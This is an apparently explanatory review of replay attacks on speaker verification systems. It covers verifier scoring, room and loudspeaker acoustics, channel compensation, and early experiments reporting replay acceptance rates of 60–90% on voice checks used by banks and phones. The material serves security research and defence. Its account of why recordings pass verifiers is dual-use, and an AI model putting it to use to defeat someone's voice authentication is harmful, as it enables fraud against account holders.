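# Replay attacks on speaker verification: early demonstrations, defences, and why replayed commands are easy to notice

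## How speaker verification works and where a replay attack enters

Speaker verification automatically checks a claimed identity by voice. A person claims to be a particular customer or the owner of a particular phone and speaks a few words, and a computer decides whether the voice matches. Banks use it to approve transactions and phone makers use it to unlock devices, as *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) notes. Commercial use dates back to at least 1993, when the American telephone company Sprint offered a calling card that opened its long-distance network by voice, as Reynolds recounts in *Automatic Speaker Recognition Using Gaussian Mixture Speaker Models* (1995). In a replay attack, the attacker plays the system a recording of the enrolled person instead of speaking.

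Speaker verification is easy to confuse with speaker identification and speech recognition. In speaker identification, the computer starts without a claimed identity and picks the voice from a known group that best fits the speech. Speech recognition works out which words someone said, whoever said them. Apple's *Personalized Hey Siri* (2018), which describes the iPhone's voice check, contrasts "who is speaking" with "what was spoken". Many household devices check the words far more strictly than the speaker, which greatly affects what an attacker can do with a recording.

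### From a voice to a decision

Campbell's tutorial *Speaker Recognition* (1997), which still describes the general scheme well, divides verification into five steps: acquiring the speech, extracting features, matching them against a model, accepting or rejecting the speaker, and enrolment. Enrolment happens first. The user supplies speech samples, and the system builds from them the model it uses in every later comparison.

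When somebody later claims to be that user, the system cuts the incoming speech into frames of roughly 10 to 30 milliseconds. Reynolds, working at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, used overlapping 20-millisecond frames, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. His system discarded frames of silence and noise, because a model that included them would partly describe the room instead of the speaker. It then converted each remaining frame into a short list of numbers, called features, that described how the sound's energy was spread across low and high frequencies.

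That spread differs between people because the resonances of the vocal tract, the passage above the vocal folds, depend on its shape. Two people saying the same vowel produce similar patterns of resonance, but at different frequencies and strengths. Pitch also helps identify a speaker, but Reynolds considered it less dependable because it is hard to measure in noise and changes with emotion and effort. This first stage has changed little. In *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, Li, Cheng and Li (2025) used 25-millisecond frames every 10 milliseconds, with 80 numbers per frame, as input to a neural network of about 600 million parameters.

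The comparison has changed much more. Reynolds represented each speaker by a Gaussian mixture model, a probability distribution made by adding together many bell-shaped ones, each standing for a characteristic shape of the vocal tract. Such a model gives the probability of any set of features $X$. The system then weighs the claimed speaker's model against models of other people, the background speakers. In logarithms, the score is

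$$\Lambda(X) = \log p(X \mid \text{claimed speaker}) - \log p(X \mid \text{background speakers}),$$

and the system accepts the claim when $\Lambda(X)$ reaches a threshold $\theta$ and rejects it otherwise. The score is therefore relative. A high value means that the claimed speaker's model explains the sound better than the alternatives do, and the alternatives in this design are other people.

Most newer systems train a neural network to compress a whole utterance into one list of numbers, an embedding or "voiceprint". The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the enrolment embedding $e$ and the test embedding $t$:

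$$\cos(e,t) = \frac{e \cdot t}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}.$$

The cosine between two embeddings approaches 1 as their directions converge. In Apple's system, a new user says five short phrases containing "Hey Siri", and the phone stores an embedding of each in the user's profile. When the phone next detects "Hey Siri", it computes an embedding of those words, takes its cosine with each stored embedding, and averages the results. If the average exceeds a fixed threshold, the phone wakes. The phone also adds embeddings of accepted utterances to the profile until it holds 40, so the profile comes to include speech from kitchens and cars as well as the clean speech from set-up. Apple acknowledged that enough wrongly accepted speech early on would corrupt the profile.

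### Known phrases and free speech

Apple's check is text-dependent, meaning that it works on a phrase known in advance. A text-dependent system can use the same phrase every time, such as "Hey Siri", or prompt for a different one at each attempt. The prompts in YOHO, a speech collection made for the US government to test verifiers, resembled combination-lock numbers, such as "twenty-six, eighty-one, fifty-seven". A text-independent system accepts any speech. It suits applications with no control over what people say, but verification is harder because the test may contain sounds that the enrolment did not.

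A system that knows the expected phrase can check the words as well as the voice. *Text-Dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) Challenge 2024* (2026) describes an entry that multiplies a speaker score by the probability that the utterance contains the right phrase. The product should be low if either the speaker or the phrase is wrong, but a recording of the right person saying the right phrase can satisfy both factors. Reynolds noted in 1995 that an impostor could record a user's personal pass phrase and play it back. He suggested that changing the phrase regularly would help, and prompting takes that idea further.

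### Obeying a command without checking the speaker

A voice assistant has to recognise words to be useful, but it does not have to verify who is speaking. On Google's home devices, Voice Match compares a speaker's voice with those of enrolled users. If the match fails, Google treats the request as a guest query and withholds personal results, such as reminders and calendar entries. The guest can still ask for music, which plays from the default service of the first person who set up the feature, according to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*. Google also tells owners that a device may mistake a recording of their voice for them and give their information to whoever is there.

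Amazon's Alexa works similarly. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists mostly personalisation uses, such as calendars, news, reminders and music. According to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, the owner can choose to restrict purchases to recognised voices, but this setting doesn't cover digital purchases such as Kindle books.

Apple's design checks the speaker before it acts, but the 2018 version checked only the trigger phrase and then processed whatever request followed. Apple also reported better results in research that used the whole utterance. Apple said the check was meant to reduce unintended activations, in which phones woke when other people said "Hey Siri" or something like it. A check that does this well may still offer little protection against someone who is trying to get past it.

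Passing speaker verification and having a command obeyed are different outcomes. A replayed command is a recorded or synthetic instruction played aloud to a voice assistant. If the assistant serves guests, the command may work even in a voice that resembles no enrolled user's. A replay attack on a bank's verifier has to get a particular person's voice accepted. Measuring how often one of these attacks succeeds does not show how often the other would.

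### Two errors and one number

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate, which researchers quote most often, is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 genuine attempts and 10,000 impostor attempts, and the equal error rate is 3%. At that threshold the system refuses 30 genuine attempts and accepts 300 impostor attempts. The counts differ because each rate is a share of a different total. Of the 1,270 attempts the system accepts, 970 are genuine and 300, nearly a quarter, are from impostors. With only 100 impostor attempts, the same verifier at the same threshold would accept about three.

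Nobody has to operate a system at the threshold where the errors are equal. Muckenhirn, Korshunov and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term Spectral Statistics for Voice Presentation Attack Detection*, point out that false acceptances cost more when the voice protects an account, while forensic work has more to fear from false rejections. With its best network, Apple's complete feature refused 5.2% of genuine attempts and accepted 3.2% of impostors. Researchers who want to account for such preferences use a detection cost, which for a threshold $\theta$ is

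$$\text{cost}(\theta) = g\,r\,R(\theta) + (1-g)\,a\,A(\theta).$$

Here $R$ and $A$ are the false rejection and false acceptance rates at that threshold, $r$ and $a$ are the costs of one false rejection and one false acceptance, and $g$ is the share of attempts that the evaluator expects to be genuine. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* that speaker verification research had long ago replaced the equal error rate as its primary measure with costs like this one. Most papers still report the equal error rate, probably because it is a single number that needs no assumptions about costs.

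Equal error rates have fallen sharply. On VoxCeleb1-O, a standard test made from celebrities' YouTube videos, *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) gives 8.8% for an older statistical method and 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used neural network. Li and colleagues reached 0.12%. Their approach had an equal error rate of 4.67% on CN-Celeb, so even the ordinary error rate depends on the speakers and recordings tested as well as on the verifier.

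### The impostor who makes no effort

The impostors in all these tests are other people speaking in their own voices. Researchers call them "zero-effort" impostors, which *a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) defines as casual impostors who make no concerted attempt to deceive the system. An equal error rate of 3% means that the system accepts 3% of these impostors' attempts when its threshold is set so that it also rejects 3% of genuine attempts. This is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how often a deliberate attack would succeed.

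Shim, Tak and colleagues (2022), in *Baseline Systems for the First Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification Challenge*, tested a single ECAPA-TDNN verifier first against ordinary impostors and then against artificial speech made to resemble the enrolled speakers. The equal error rate was 1.63% in the first test and 30.75% overall in the second. Across the 13 methods used to produce the artificial speech, the rate ranged from 1.85% to 60.71%. A rate above 50% means that the typical fake scored higher than the typical genuine attempt. None of these attacks was a replay, so the figures do not measure how often replay succeeds, which researchers tested in separate experiments, but they do show that a verifier's accuracy against ordinary impostors does not indicate how well it resists spoofing.

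Even this second equal error rate is somewhat artificial, because it uses a new threshold chosen with the attacks in view. A deployed system's threshold has usually been set on ordinary use. The spoofing false acceptance rate, which is the share of attacks accepted at that existing threshold, is therefore a more practical measure. In the worked example, if the threshold stayed the same and 600 of 1,000 attacks passed, the spoofing false acceptance rate would be 60%, while the false acceptance rate for ordinary impostors would still be 3%.

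Recent work treats spoofing as part of the verification task. In *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort attempts into genuine speech from the enrolled person, genuine speech from somebody else, and spoofed speech, and require the system to accept only the first. The cost measure in *a-DCF* adds a third term for accepted attacks. To weight the terms, Tan and colleagues use a standard setting that assumes 94.05% of attempts come from the enrolled person, 0.95% come from ordinary impostors and 5% are attacks. These proportions are chosen for evaluation and are not evidence of how often people attack real systems.

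### Where the recording enters

Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues (2019), in *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances*, sort attacks on verifiers into four classes. In impersonation, a person mimics the target's voice. In replay, the attacker presents a recording of the target's speech. Speech synthesis generates the target's voice from text, and voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like another's.

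Impersonation has the weakest record of the four attacks. In one crowdsourced study that Sahidullah and colleagues review, impersonators raised their average scores but did not exceed those of the people they were imitating. Other studies found some increase in errors, depending on the mimic and the system. Replay, by contrast, uses the target's own voice. It also requires no skill in speech processing, which is why Muckenhirn and colleagues judged it the most viable of the attacks that use recorded or artificial speech. Definitions of spoofing vary. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, defines it as the use of speech generation against a verifier, which would exclude replay, whereas most of the literature on verification includes it.

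The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1 identifies nine points where someone could attack a biometric system, from the sensor to the final decision. The first two concern the incoming speech. In a physical access attack, sound reaches the microphone through the air. In a logical access attack, the attacker bypasses the microphone and inserts a signal after it, which requires access to the system's software and some knowledge of how it works. Synthetic speech can enter by either route, since a loudspeaker can play it as easily as a recording.

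The difference matters for defence because a signal inserted after the microphone may never have passed through a loudspeaker or crossed the room where the device stands. A countermeasure (a component that tries to tell live speech from replayed or artificial speech) therefore cannot rely on finding the traces that the loudspeaker and room leave. A replay in the usual sense passes through both and enters at the first of Campbell's five steps. The system then cuts the recording into frames, extracts features and computes a score as it would for a live speaker, because no step in the basic design tests how the sound was made.

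## Why a recording still sounds like the speaker to the system

When the enrolled person speaks to the system, the sound crosses one room and enters one microphone. In a replay, the voice first crosses the room where the attacker records it and enters the recording microphone. A loudspeaker later plays the recording, and the sound crosses a second room to the verifier's microphone. Each stage changes the sound measurably, yet the verifier often gives the result a score close to that of live speech.

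### The replay chain as an equation

Alegre, Janicki and Evans (2014), in *Re-assessing the threat of replay spoofing attacks against automatic speaker verification*, wrote the chain as

$$y(t) = x(t) * mic(t) * a(t) * spk(t) * b(t).$$

Here $x(t)$ is the enrolled person's speech, $y(t)$ is the replayed signal, and the star stands for convolution. The terms $mic(t)$ and $spk(t)$ describe the recording microphone and the loudspeaker, while $a(t)$ and $b(t)$ describe the recording room and the replay room. The equation leaves out the verifier's own microphone, which live speech also passes through.

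Each term after $x(t)$ is an impulse response, which is what comes out of a device or room when a single very short click goes in. In a room, the click arrives first by the direct path and then as weaker copies reflected from the walls, floor and ceiling. Speech behaves like a rapid succession of clicks of different strengths. Each click produces a scaled copy of the response, and convolution adds up the overlapping copies. *RealClass* (2025), a project that simulates classroom acoustics, uses convolution to make clean speech sound as it would in a particular room.

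Suppose a signal has two samples, 1 and 2, and a room passes on each sample immediately and again at half strength two steps later. The room's response is then (1, 0, 0.5). The first sample produces 1, 0, 0.5. The second starts one step later and produces 2, 0, 1. Together they give 1, 2, 0.5, 1.

The order of the convolutions doesn't affect the result, so the equation can put the microphone before the room. In terms of frequency, convolution becomes multiplication, so each stage multiplies the strength of every frequency by that frequency's own factor. This holds only if the system is linear and doesn't change over time. *Machine Learning in Acoustics* (2025) notes that room responses usually rest on this assumption. A loudspeaker that distorts breaks it by adding new frequencies, and a person walking through the room during the recording breaks it by changing the room's response. The equation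 also leaves out background noise.

Alegre and colleagues then considered what they regarded as the worst case, an attacker who already has a high-quality recording. They neglected the first microphone and the first room, which leaves

$$y(t) = x(t) * spk(t) * b(t).$$

They simulated replays through this shorter chain by convolving conversations from standard American test collections with the measured responses of a smartphone's loudspeaker and a furnished office.

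### What survives

A linear, unchanging recording and playback chain can strengthen, weaken or delay a frequency, but cannot shift it to another frequency. If a vowel has a vocal tract resonance near 500 hertz, a loudspeaker with weak bass will weaken that peak but will not move it to 600 hertz. A steeply sloping response can shift the apparent peak slightly, but the pattern of resonances across many sounds remains, and Reynolds's features and their successors represent this pattern.

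*On the study of replay and voice conversion attacks to text-dependent speaker verification* (Wu and Li, 2015) divides speech into timbre, prosody (melody and rhythm) and language content. A recording of a fixed pass phrase can match the enrolled person in all three. Wu and Li compared the spectrogram of a live utterance, which plots its energy by time and frequency, with that of its replay and found the two hard to tell apart. When they replaced ordinary impostors with replays, the impostor scores shifted towards the genuine scores, and the two distributions overlapped considerably. The genuine users in this test had enrolled on one device and spoke into another, so the verifier already had to tolerate a change of microphone.

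Modelling the order of sounds does not obviously protect a verifier against replay. Evans, Kinnunen and colleagues (2014), in *Speaker Recognition Anti-Spoofing*, observed that the standard verifiers of the time ignored this order, and suggested that using it might give some protection against spoofing. Wu and Li compared a verifier that modelled the order with one that did not. The first resisted voice conversion better, but they judged the two equally vulnerable to replay. This is unsurprising, since a recording keeps the sounds in their original order.

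### What the extra devices and the second room add

The added devices leave their marks mainly at high frequencies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *A Study on Replay Attack and Anti-Spoofing for Automatic Speaker Verification*, split the spectrum into 23 bands and calculated for each band $i$ the ratio

$$F_i = \frac{(\mu_i^{g} - \mu_i^{r})^2}{v_i^{g} + v_i^{r}},$$

where $\mu_i^{g}$ and $\mu_i^{r}$ are the average values for genuine and replayed speech and $v_i^{g}$ and $v_i^{r}$ are the variances. A high ratio means that the band separates the two kinds of speech well. The highest ratios came from the high-frequency bands. The pattern hardly changed with the speaker or the phrase, but it changed a great deal with the playback and recording devices, mostly in the low and middle bands. Most verifiers look least closely at the high frequencies, because the mel scale on which they usually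 build their features gives fine detail to low frequencies and little to high ones. With the same simple replay detector, mel features gave an equal error rate of 24.87%, while features that reversed the emphasis gave 8.85%.

Part of the mark that replay leaves at high frequencies may come from digitising the sound twice. Before a microphone signal is digitised, a filter removes frequencies too high for the sampling rate to represent. A replay passes through such a filter once during recording and again at the verifier. Witkowski (2025), in *Robust speaker verification with reverberation suppression and spoofing detection*, argues that this double filtering alters the frequencies just below the limit. In the experiments, features from the upper band detected replays better than features from the whole spectrum. This fits the explanation, but the loudspeaker could also have contributed to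 the difference.

Gaubitch and Looney (2024), in *On the Role of Room Acoustics in Audio Presentation Attack Detection*, point out that live speech undergoes one room response, $h_A$, while a replay also undergoes the response of a second room, giving $h_A * h_B$. In the toy example, sending the response (1, 0, 0.5) through an identical room gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 0.25). There are now two echoes instead of one, and the first is as strong as the direct sound.

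Real rooms produce far more echoes. In a box-shaped room, the number of reflections that have arrived grows with the cube of the time elapsed. After two rooms it grows with the sixth power, because each echo from the first room sets off a full set of echoes in the second. The energy also changes shape. If it dies away with time constant $\tau_A$ in one room and a longer constant $\tau_B$ in the other, the combined energy follows

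$$e^{-t/\tau_B} - e^{-t/\tau_A}.$$

This expression starts at zero, rises, and then falls at roughly the decay rate of the more reverberant room. In a single room, the corresponding energy falls from the start.

Reflections also make the spectrum uneven by reinforcing some frequencies and cancelling others. Gaubitch and Looney measured this unevenness as a standard deviation, using 31 measured and 500 simulated room responses, and found that it centred on about 5.6 decibels for one room and close to 8 for two. The one-room and two-room results overlap when direct sound outweighs the reflections. Reverberation time was a poorer guide, because two rooms together usually produce one that a single ordinary room could also produce.

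### The same chain with several microphones

Smart speakers often have several microphones, which receive the same sound at slightly different times. Neri and Virtanen (2025), in *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection*, model this by following each path that the sound can take through a room, whether direct or by way of reflections. For live speech, the signal at the device is

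$$\mathbf{X}_{gen}(f) = S_0(f)\sum_k \mathbf{S}(f,\theta_k) \odot \mathbf{H}^{gen}_k(f) \odot \mathbf{M}(f,\phi_k).$$

The spectrum of the speech is $S_0$. For each path $k$, $\mathbf{S}$ describes how strongly the talker radiates in the path's starting direction $\theta_k$, $\mathbf{H}_k$ describes what happens to the sound along the path, and $\mathbf{M}$ describes how the microphones respond to sound arriving from direction $\phi_k$. Bold letters have one entry per microphone, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry.

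A replay needs two such steps, one for the attacker's single-microphone recording $Y$ and one for its playback:

$$Y(f) = S_0(f)\sum_k S(f,\theta_k)\,H^{spf}_k(f)\,M_{spf}(f,\phi_k),$$

$$\mathbf{X}_{rep}(f) = Y(f)\sum_k \mathbf{L}(f,\theta_k) \odot \mathbf{H}^{rep}_k(f) \odot \mathbf{M}(f,\phi_k).$$

The loudspeaker's radiation pattern $\mathbf{L}$ replaces the talker's. Substituting the first line into the second multiplies one sum over paths by another, which Neri and Virtanen describe as "double" reverberation. With 20 paths in each room, the replay contains 400 combinations of paths. Unlike the 2014 equation, this model accounts for direction, so a mouth and a loudspeaker can excite the room differently even when they emit the same signal.

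Neri and Virtanen used the model to test how much the first recording stage matters. They took echo-free speech from 107 people and simulated a device with two microphones. In one version, the replayed speech carried the effects of a first room and recording microphone. In the other, the loudspeaker played the echo-free speech directly, much as in the simplified equation of 2014. With speech sampled at 16 kilohertz and background noise arriving from all around, their two-microphone replay detector had an equal error rate of 6.1% in the first version and 24.5% in the second. Much of what the detector used therefore came from the first stage. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the room from those of the microphone, because the second version removes both.

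Results from a simulation can also depend on its shortcuts. When Neri and Virtanen copied identical noise to both microphones, the error in the first version of their work fell to 2.8%, probably because the detector exploited the artificial match. Detectors trained on simulated speech with more realistic noise did worse than chance in most of the real environments tested. A later version had better results in a lounge but remained at or worse than chance in a quiet study room. The researchers attributed the study room result mainly to a wider range of positions than they had simulated. *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), a collection of speech with simulated echoes, lists other details that such simulations may miss, including irregular objects, uneven surface materials and conditions that change over time. The real recordings come from ReMASC, the only large replay collection made with several different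 microphone arrays. In *Evaluation Framework for Multi-Channel Spoofing Detection Through Redesign of the ReMASC Corpus*, Yamaguchi, Shiota and Tawara (2026) found its mix of recording conditions too uneven for a fair comparison between devices.

### Why tolerance of microphones can favour replay

Genuine users change phones and rooms, so a verifier cannot reject speech just because it carries unfamiliar device and room effects. Witkowski describes a large drop in accuracy when enrolment and test conditions differ. Designers therefore try to keep the channel (everything that alters the sound between the mouth and the stored signal) from affecting the comparison.

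One common method shows the difficulty clearly. A microphone with a fixed response $C(f)$ multiplies the spectrum of every frame by the same factors, so in logarithms it adds the same amount to each frame $n$:

$$\log|Y_n(f)| = \log|X_n(f)| + \log|C(f)|.$$

If the system subtracts the average over all frames, it removes $\log|C(f)|$, whether $C(f)$ describes a customer's new phone or an attacker's loudspeaker. The removal is exact only when the response is short compared with a frame. Long echoes spill into later frames and partly survive, as does noise.

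More elaborate methods learn from many recordings which differences come from the channel and discount them. Evans and colleagues argued that these methods could make a verifier mistake synthetic or converted speech for the target's own voice heard through another channel, though they acknowledged evidence that such compensation might instead make verifiers more robust to voice conversion. Their argument is only about what could happen, but it seems to fit replay even better, since a replay really is the target's voice heard through another channel.

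The six verifiers that Alegre and colleagues tested in 2014 give only mixed support to the idea that channel compensation makes a verifier more vulnerable to replay. Three added compensation to an otherwise similar design, and each ran with and without a further adjustment of the scores, giving six comparisons. Compensation lowered the equal error rate under replay in five of them and raised it by 0.23 percentage points in the other. But the most advanced verifier, which also compensated for the channel, accepted the largest share of replays among the three for which they reported that figure. That verifier differed from the others in more than its compensation, and its threshold was more lenient, refusing only about 3% of genuine attempts against 6% to 9% for the other two.

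Shim, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Replay Spoofing-aware Text-independent Speaker Verification*, tested the conflict more directly. They reasoned that a verifier has to discard information about the device while a replay detector depends on it, so one network should struggle to do both. A network trained only to recognise speakers had an equal error rate of 9.58% against ordinary impostors. When they trained it to detect replays as well, the rate rose to 17.53%. The error rate of a separate replay detector rose from 10.60% to 12.17% when they added speaker recognition to its training. Both results are consistent with the conflict, but the training data contained only 4,724 utterances from 18 people, and the researchers noted that very small changes to a network greatly affected its results.

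The speaker network kept some trace of the replay. The equal error rate between replayed and genuine attempts was 33.72%, but it would have been about 50% if both had received the same range of scores. Replaying the speech therefore lowered the scores somewhat. Shim and colleagues cut the equal error rate across ordinary impostors and replays together from 19.98% to 15.63% by training the two networks separately and combining their outputs, but the error against ordinary impostors alone rose from 9.58% to 14.32%.

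More recent recordings also suggest that verifiers and detectors respond to different things. For *J-SPAW2*, a Japanese collection of live and spoofed speech, Shiota, Horie and colleagues (2026) replayed recordings under different conditions. The conditions in which replays were most likely to pass the verifier were not the ones in which the detectors performed worst.

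## What the early experiments showed

Speaker recognition specialists knew that a recording could fool a verifier well before anyone tested how often it did. Van Leeuwen (2003), in *Speaker verification systems and security considerations*, called a plain recording of the victim's voice perhaps the most trivial attack and wrote that the field had long recognised it, citing George Doddington's 1985 review of speaker recognition. In most experiments between 1999 and 2015, verifiers that accepted a few percent of ordinary impostors accepted more than half of the recordings. The acceptance rates for recordings ranged from 11% to 100%, and differences between the tests explain much of that range.

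### Warnings before measurements

Reynolds had "an impostor with a tape recorder" in mind when he gave his 1995 advice about changing pass phrases. Two years later, Campbell thought designers could make verifiers somewhat robust against tape recorders. He described systems that prompted users for unpredictable number phrases and used speech recognition to check the reply. But the tests he reported used casual impostors. One verifier made only 19 false acceptances in 9,300 trials, which is an excellent result, but these trials did not measure how well it could reject recordings.

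Mats Blomberg of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, who co-wrote one of the first studies, was still raising this problem in 2007. In lecture slides from that year, he pointed out that researchers measured performance with casual impostors, and asked how well verifiers would withstand real attempts. He gave the example of a thief who has stolen a bank card and knows its PIN, but must also pass a voice check set to refuse only 1% of genuine customers. Judging by results from an entrance system at his institute, Blomberg estimated that the voice check would stop about 80% of impostors. This estimate assumes that the thief speaks in his own voice. If the thief had a recording that passed 80% of the time, the check would stop only 20% of attempts.

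Van Leeuwen wrote that a verifier has very little use if a simple recording can defeat it. His list of experiments worth running covered impersonators, members of the same family, voice conversion and speech synthesis, but not plain recordings, perhaps because a remedy already seemed to exist. He noted that systems generally countered recordings by asking for a particular utterance and checking the words, and Evans and colleagues described much the same practice in 2014. Few researchers measured replay, possibly in part because they regarded it as a solved problem.

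### The first measurements, on a handful of people

Lindberg and Blomberg (1999), in *Vulnerability in speaker verification*, assumed a worst case in which the impostor knows a lot about the victim and the system. They tested their verifier with three kinds of speech: joined pieces of the victim's recorded speech, a resynthesised version of that speech, and artificial speech built from diphones, which are short units that run from the middle of one sound to the middle of the next. The joined recordings are the closest of the three to a replay attack.

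According to Evans and colleagues, these recordings consisted of digits, and the verifier was text-dependent and modelled the order of sounds. With the threshold set for ordinary impostors, the false acceptance rate rose from 1% to 89% for male speech and from 5% to 100% for female speech. Alegre and colleagues add that the experiment involved only two speakers, so each figure comes from attacks on one person.

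It is also doubtful whether the figures measure replay in the usual sense. Evans and colleagues count the experiment as replay, but their definition covers joined segments as well as continuous recordings. Neither they nor Alegre and colleagues mention a loudspeaker or a room when describing it. The safest reading is that the verifier accepted the victim's recorded digits in a new order. The result does not show how many it would still have accepted if they had been played through the air.

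The small number of speakers matters more than it may seem to. Suppose researchers choose $n$ people at random and find that an attack works against all of them. The smallest share $p$ of the whole population that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

$$p^n = 0.05.$$

$p$ is about 22% for two people, 55% for five and 95% for sixty. Repeating the attack thousands of times on the same two people does not change $p$, because it only gives a more precise result for those two. Lindberg and Blomberg's experiment therefore showed that a verifier could fail almost completely, but not how common such failures were.

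At the same conference, Genoud and Chollet (1999), in *Deliberate imposture*, criticised the standard way of testing. Recent large trials of text-dependent verifiers had produced false acceptance rates of about 1%, but mostly with impostors who were not really trying to fool the system. They proposed testing with more realistic impostors. One of their methods assembled a registered speaker's password from pieces of that person's other recorded sentences, so a user might be vulnerable even if the password itself had never been recorded. They also wanted to learn which features of speech vary within one person and which vary between people.

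The next experiment that later reviews discuss in any detail came eleven years later, in 2010, when Villalba and Lleida studied text-independent verification over the telephone. They recorded five speakers with close and distant microphones and sent the speech over analogue and digital lines. Their verifier used joint factor analysis, a statistical method that compensates for the effects of the channel. Replay raised its error rate from 1% to almost 70%.

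Later accounts differ on which error rate this was. Alegre and colleagues describe it as the false acceptance rate at a threshold set on ordinary impostors, whereas Evans and colleagues call it the equal error rate. Both accounts date from 2014, and Evans and Alegre worked on both. An equal error rate of 70% would mean that the typical replay scored higher than live speech, which would be odd for distant recordings because they pick up extra echoes and noise. A false acceptance rate of 70% would mean only that most replays cleared the existing threshold, as they did in other experiments. The account by Alegre and colleagues is therefore more plausible, though only the original paper could settle the question.

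Evans and colleagues considered the replay evidence available in 2014 statistically weak. The experiments typically involved no more than 15 speakers, and one that reported a false acceptance rate of 93% gave no error rate without the attack for comparison. Evans and colleagues still took the gap between performance with and without attacks as a sign of real vulnerability. This seems fair, since a rise from 1% to nearly 70% is hard to attribute to chance, though a test on five speakers can't establish how large the rise would be for other people.

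### A large test with simulated replays

To test replay on the same scale as other attacks, Alegre and colleagues used telephone conversations from evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each speaker enrolled with one side of a five-minute conversation, or about two and a half minutes of speech. The evaluation included roughly 1,000 genuine attempts and 10,000 impostor attempts, all by men.

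The researchers measured each attack by replacing the impostor attempts with spoofed ones and leaving the genuine attempts unchanged. They simulated the replays with the shortened equation instead of playing recordings aloud. They repeated the test with voice conversion and speech synthesis. They hypothesised that attacks requiring more effort would work better, which would have made replay the weakest of the three.

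The six verifiers ranged from a Gaussian mixture model like Reynolds's to an i-vector system, which was the most advanced kind at the time. An i-vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that summarises a whole utterance, much as a neural network's embedding does today.

Each verifier ran with and without score normalisation, a standard adjustment that corrects for some utterances scoring high against everybody. In its basic form, the system compares the utterance with models of many other people and calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of those scores. It then replaces the original score $\Lambda$ with

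$$\tilde{\Lambda} = \frac{\Lambda - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

There is little reason to expect normalisation to expose a replay, because the target's recorded voice, like the live voice, should match the target's model much better than other people's models. In the experiment, normalisation changed the equal error rate under replay by at most 3.4 percentage points, and it made two of the six verifiers slightly worse.

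Replay raised the verifiers' equal error rates from between 2.98% and 9.08% to between 24.25% and 32.91%. The i-vector system was the most accurate against ordinary impostors, but its equal error rate rose from 2.98% to 30.69%. At its existing threshold, which refused about 3% of genuine attempts, it accepted 80.86% of replays, compared with 2.98% of ordinary impostor attempts. Without score normalisation, it accepted 92.56% of replays.

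Alegre and colleagues reported both measures for three of the verifiers, and the results below are those with score normalisation. "Accepted" is the share of attempts that passed at the ordinary threshold, and all figures are percentages.

| Attempts | Mixture model: equal error rate | Mixture model: accepted | Supervector system: equal error rate | Supervector system: accepted | i-vector system: equal error rate | i-vector system: accepted |
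|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary impostors | 8.63 | 8.63 | 5.72 | 5.72 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Replay | 32.62 | 58.86 | 24.25 | 60.49 | 30.69 | 80.86 |
| Voice conversion | 33.69 | 91.37 | 23.97 | 73.16 | 19.30 | 84.67 |
| Speech synthesis | 27.29 | 71.83 | 11.91 | 56.49 | 10.82 | 30.00 |

The supervector system joins the average values from a speaker's mixture model into one long list, compensates for the channel, and classifies the result. Of the six verifiers, it had the lowest equal error rate under replay, but it still accepted three in five replays.

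A stricter threshold would not have made the i-vector system practical. Reducing its acceptance of replays to 30.69% would have meant rejecting 30.69% of genuine attempts as well. A bank could hardly turn away that many of its customers' calls, especially when nearly a third of recordings would still be accepted.

This test was large enough to answer the main objection to the earlier ones, but its simulation has other problems. It left out background noise, loudspeaker distortion and the first recording stage, among other things, which might have raised the replays' scores. The original speech also came from telephone calls, which carry nothing above about 4 kilohertz, so both live and replayed speech lacked the high frequencies where Li and colleagues later found the clearest marks of replay. This is realistic for telephone banking, but a device with a better microphone might pick up more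 evidence of a replay.

### Real recordings and real loudspeakers

In 2015 Wu and Li tested replays that had passed through the air. They used recordings of 30 men and 30 women from RSR2015, a collection of short phrases spoken into phones and other mobile devices, and set up each person's verifier for one of ten known pass phrases. They played every genuine test utterance through a laptop, re-recorded it, and submitted the new recording as an impostor's attempt.

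Their verifier that modelled the order of sounds accepted 2.92% of ordinary impostors for men and 2.39% for women. At the same threshold, it accepted 78.36% of replays for men and 73.14% for women. The simpler verifier's acceptance rate rose from 4.01% to 74.32% for men and from 3.67% to 65.28% for women. These replay rates are close to those Alegre and colleagues obtained by simulation, even though the phrases lasted only about three seconds and the verifiers were quite different. The agreement makes it less likely that the simulated results were mainly an artefact of the equation.

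The test contained 103,474 replay attempts but only about 3,600 separate recordings. Each recording appeared about 29 times because Wu and Li reused the same replay for every impostor who might have attacked a given person. This reuse leaves the percentages almost unchanged, but they are less certain than they would be with 103,474 separate recordings.

Their attacker also had a strong advantage. Each replay was a copy of an utterance that the target had spoken to the verifier, so it had the right words, spoken in the target's normal way. The verifier would have accepted at least 95% of the originals. Wu and Li therefore measured how much one extra passage through a loudspeaker and microphone lowers the chance of acceptance when everything else favours the attacker. Someone with only a chance recording of the victim talking about something else would not have the pass phrase.

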